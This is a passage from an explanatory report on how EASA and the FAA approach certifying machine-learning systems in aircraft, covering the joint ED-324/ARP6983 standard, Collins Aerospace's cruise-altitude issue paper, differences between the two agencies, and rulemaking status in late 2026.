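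The FAA began later. In 2022 an advisory committee recommended that the agency work on AI assurance, and in June of that year the agency hired a chief scientific adviser on the subject, according to Trung Pham, who holds that post, in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2024). After meetings with industry, the agency set out its plans in 2024 in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It planned to use existing rules and methods wherever they work, begin with lower-risk uses and adapt its methods as it gained experience. It also planned to treat "learned" AI, which no longer changes, separately from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation.

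The FAA uses issue papers to settle certification problems that existing guidance does not cover. Each paper records the problem and the solution that the FAA and the applicant agree on.

Collins Aerospace took this route with a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitudes to the pilot. The conventional algorithm needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a small neural network instead. Collins chose the function as a low-risk trial. The network only advises and the pilot decides, so the function is at level D.

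Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network and its intended operating conditions. The paper also covered the training data, how Collins had collected and prepared it, the training procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The two sides then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules and recorded the agreement in an issue paper that applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. Neither the FAA nor EASA relaxed its requirements on the grounds that the network was only one component of the software.

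So an applicant can make progress without the joint committee's standard, at least at level D. But an issue paper only settles what evidence the FAA will accept in a particular case, and the product still needs approval. Recommended Cruise Level was also an unusually easy case, because Collins could presumably compare the network's answers with those of the conventional algorithm. A company whose network finds runways in camera images may have no comparable algorithm to check it against.

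The FAA admits in its roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods makes it harder to bring products to market. Some people in the industry like the approach anyway. One person quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* said the FAA wants companies to "help teach the regulator". Another saw no need to "reinvent assurance", saying that a feature's behavior matters, not whether it uses a neural network.

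### What each regulator wants from the standard

EASA is mainly worried that ED-324 will come too late for RMT.0742, its rulemaking task on AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that, for EASA to recognise the standard, it must keep covering both aircraft and ATM/ANS, deal with machine learning constituents from end to end, and reflect a wide range of industry practice, based on use cases, research and current certification projects.

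The committee can meet these conditions without redesigning the standard. Draft 7 already meets the first two. The use cases are the weak point, since the committee's report on them is not due until June 2027.

The FAA has a more fundamental objection, which is that the standard focuses mostly on how developers build a model and not enough on the model installed in the aircraft. In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and then support with evidence.

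| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does within its intended operating conditions, and what it does outside them |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the model's output is |
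| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the data covers the full range of valid inputs |

For a system that finds runways, sensitivity might mean how far the runway's estimated position shifts when a few pixels change. The applicant would set a limit on that shift and show that the deployed system stays within it.

On its *Technical Discipline* page about machine learning, the FAA says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The agency has a point, because a team can follow a careful process and still end up with a poor model. But measurement has limits too, as Redman and colleagues' warning about testing shows. Those limits matter less at levels C and D, so the FAA's approach suits the first issue of the standard better than it would suit a later one covering levels A and B.

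The two agencies' positions are also closer than their objections suggest. EASA's concept papers require measurements of the finished model, including performance tests, robustness checks and limits on error with new inputs.

### The committee's reply

The committee presented its case at an FAA meeting in August 2025, at Pham's invitation. In its slides, it addressed the FAA's objection without mentioning it. SAE International and EUROCAE described the draft as taking a "performance-based approach", since safety in machine learning depends on how well a model performs against set thresholds and how much error is acceptable. Developers set requirements for performance and data quality at the system level, and the objectives they have to meet depend on how a failure would affect safety. The committee also cited the narrow scope of the standard's first issue as a safeguard.

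This is only a partial answer, because in the same slides the committee described the draft as a "development assurance process", which is what the FAA was worried about. The committee also said that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That is compatible with the FAA's statistical view if "correct" means that the model's errors stay within an agreed limit, but then the standard must require developers to set that limit and measure the deployed model against it. The FAA's response will probably depend on how firmly the final text requires this.

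### The cost of two regimes

Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that if the agencies cannot agree on a common process, companies will have to duplicate their certification work, at a cost that would probably rule out machine learning in aircraft. They give no figures, and their own employers would bear some of the cost. "Rule out" also seems too strong, because data records and test results prepared for one agency would be useful to the other. Still, a company might have to build two different safety arguments from the same evidence, which small companies would find hard to afford.

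They recommend finishing the joint standard. They also recommend that the agencies accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU aviation safety agreement and work together on pilot projects. In the meantime, they advise companies to develop their models in a modular way that can satisfy the stricter agency on each point.

The standard would not remove every difference between EASA and the FAA. EASA's guidance refers to "human-AI teaming", whereas the FAA warns against describing AI as if it were a person and says AI cannot be a copilot. The FAA also left the ethical use of AI out of its roadmap, while EASA includes ethics in its proposed rules. The first issue of the standard leaves out human factors, so a company might need to give each agency separate evidence of how pilots work with the system.

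### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA's rulemaking responds to the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight. EASA wants aviation companies to meet these requirements through aviation rules rather than by dealing with the Act directly. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* divide the work into a general framework, general means of compliance, and changes to the rules for particular areas of aviation. They list seventeen regulations and sets of rules that may need amending, from airworthiness to ground handling.

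In November 2025, EASA told member states that it had cancelled Part AI, a planned new part of the aviation rules, according to EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025). It said it would instead use "detailed specifications", which it described as a soft-law approach that gives aviation more flexibility. That flexibility should suit a standard that the committee already plans to extend. The representative of Cyprus worried that the rules might still be out of date by 2027.

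That same month, EASA opened its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, for comment. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes its requirements as technology-independent, so an industry standard could supply the detail on machine learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

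As it had feared, EASA had to write its first proposal without a finished standard. Its own rules are also unfinished. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported during EASA's AI conference in September that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. The second proposal was still to come. The EU has also amended the AI Act, which will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). If the committee publishes the standard around the end of 2026, EASA may still be able to refer to it in the final rules.

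EASA's guidance now extends well beyond the scope of the standard. In June EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. The committee's report on reinforcement learning is not due until a year later.

The FAA has made less visible progress. At the end of September 2026, it had no draft aircraft certification policy open for comment, according to its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*. Its *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) includes work on policy for adaptive autopilots, but the first issue of the standard does not cover adaptive systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification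 processes specifically for AI.

It is unclear whether EASA has approved any machine learning system. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025, which would have met the target in the 2020 roadmap. In November 2025, EASA said it was issuing special conditions for current AI technologies. A special condition sets extra requirements for a novel design. Like the Collins issue paper, it comes before an approval and does not guarantee one.

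### What would count as recognition

EASA would signal acceptance most clearly by naming ED-324 as an acceptable means of compliance, as it did for the software standard ED-12C. It would need to do this for both aircraft and ATM/ANS, which have separate regulations. Until then, it could accept the standard project by project. Some form of recognition seems likely, because the draft shares its main concepts with EASA's concept papers, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the joint committee among the groups EASA works with. Applicants would still need other ways to meet the requirements on human factors and ethics.

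The American equivalent would be an FAA advisory circular that accepts ARP6983. The FAA has committed to using industry standards only "as appropriate", so it might add conditions, such as extra measurements of the finished model. It could also start by accepting the standard in individual issue papers.

Congress may push the FAA to make greater use of industry standards. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving issue papers. Under the bill's text, the plan would also cover how to maximize the use of industry standards in each project, though the head of the FAA would keep the final decision.

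Even if both agencies recognised the standard, an approval from one might not count in the other's market. If the FAA added requirements of its own, a European manufacturer would have to meet them before selling its system in the United States. To avoid that, each agency would have to accept the other's findings on systems developed under the standard.
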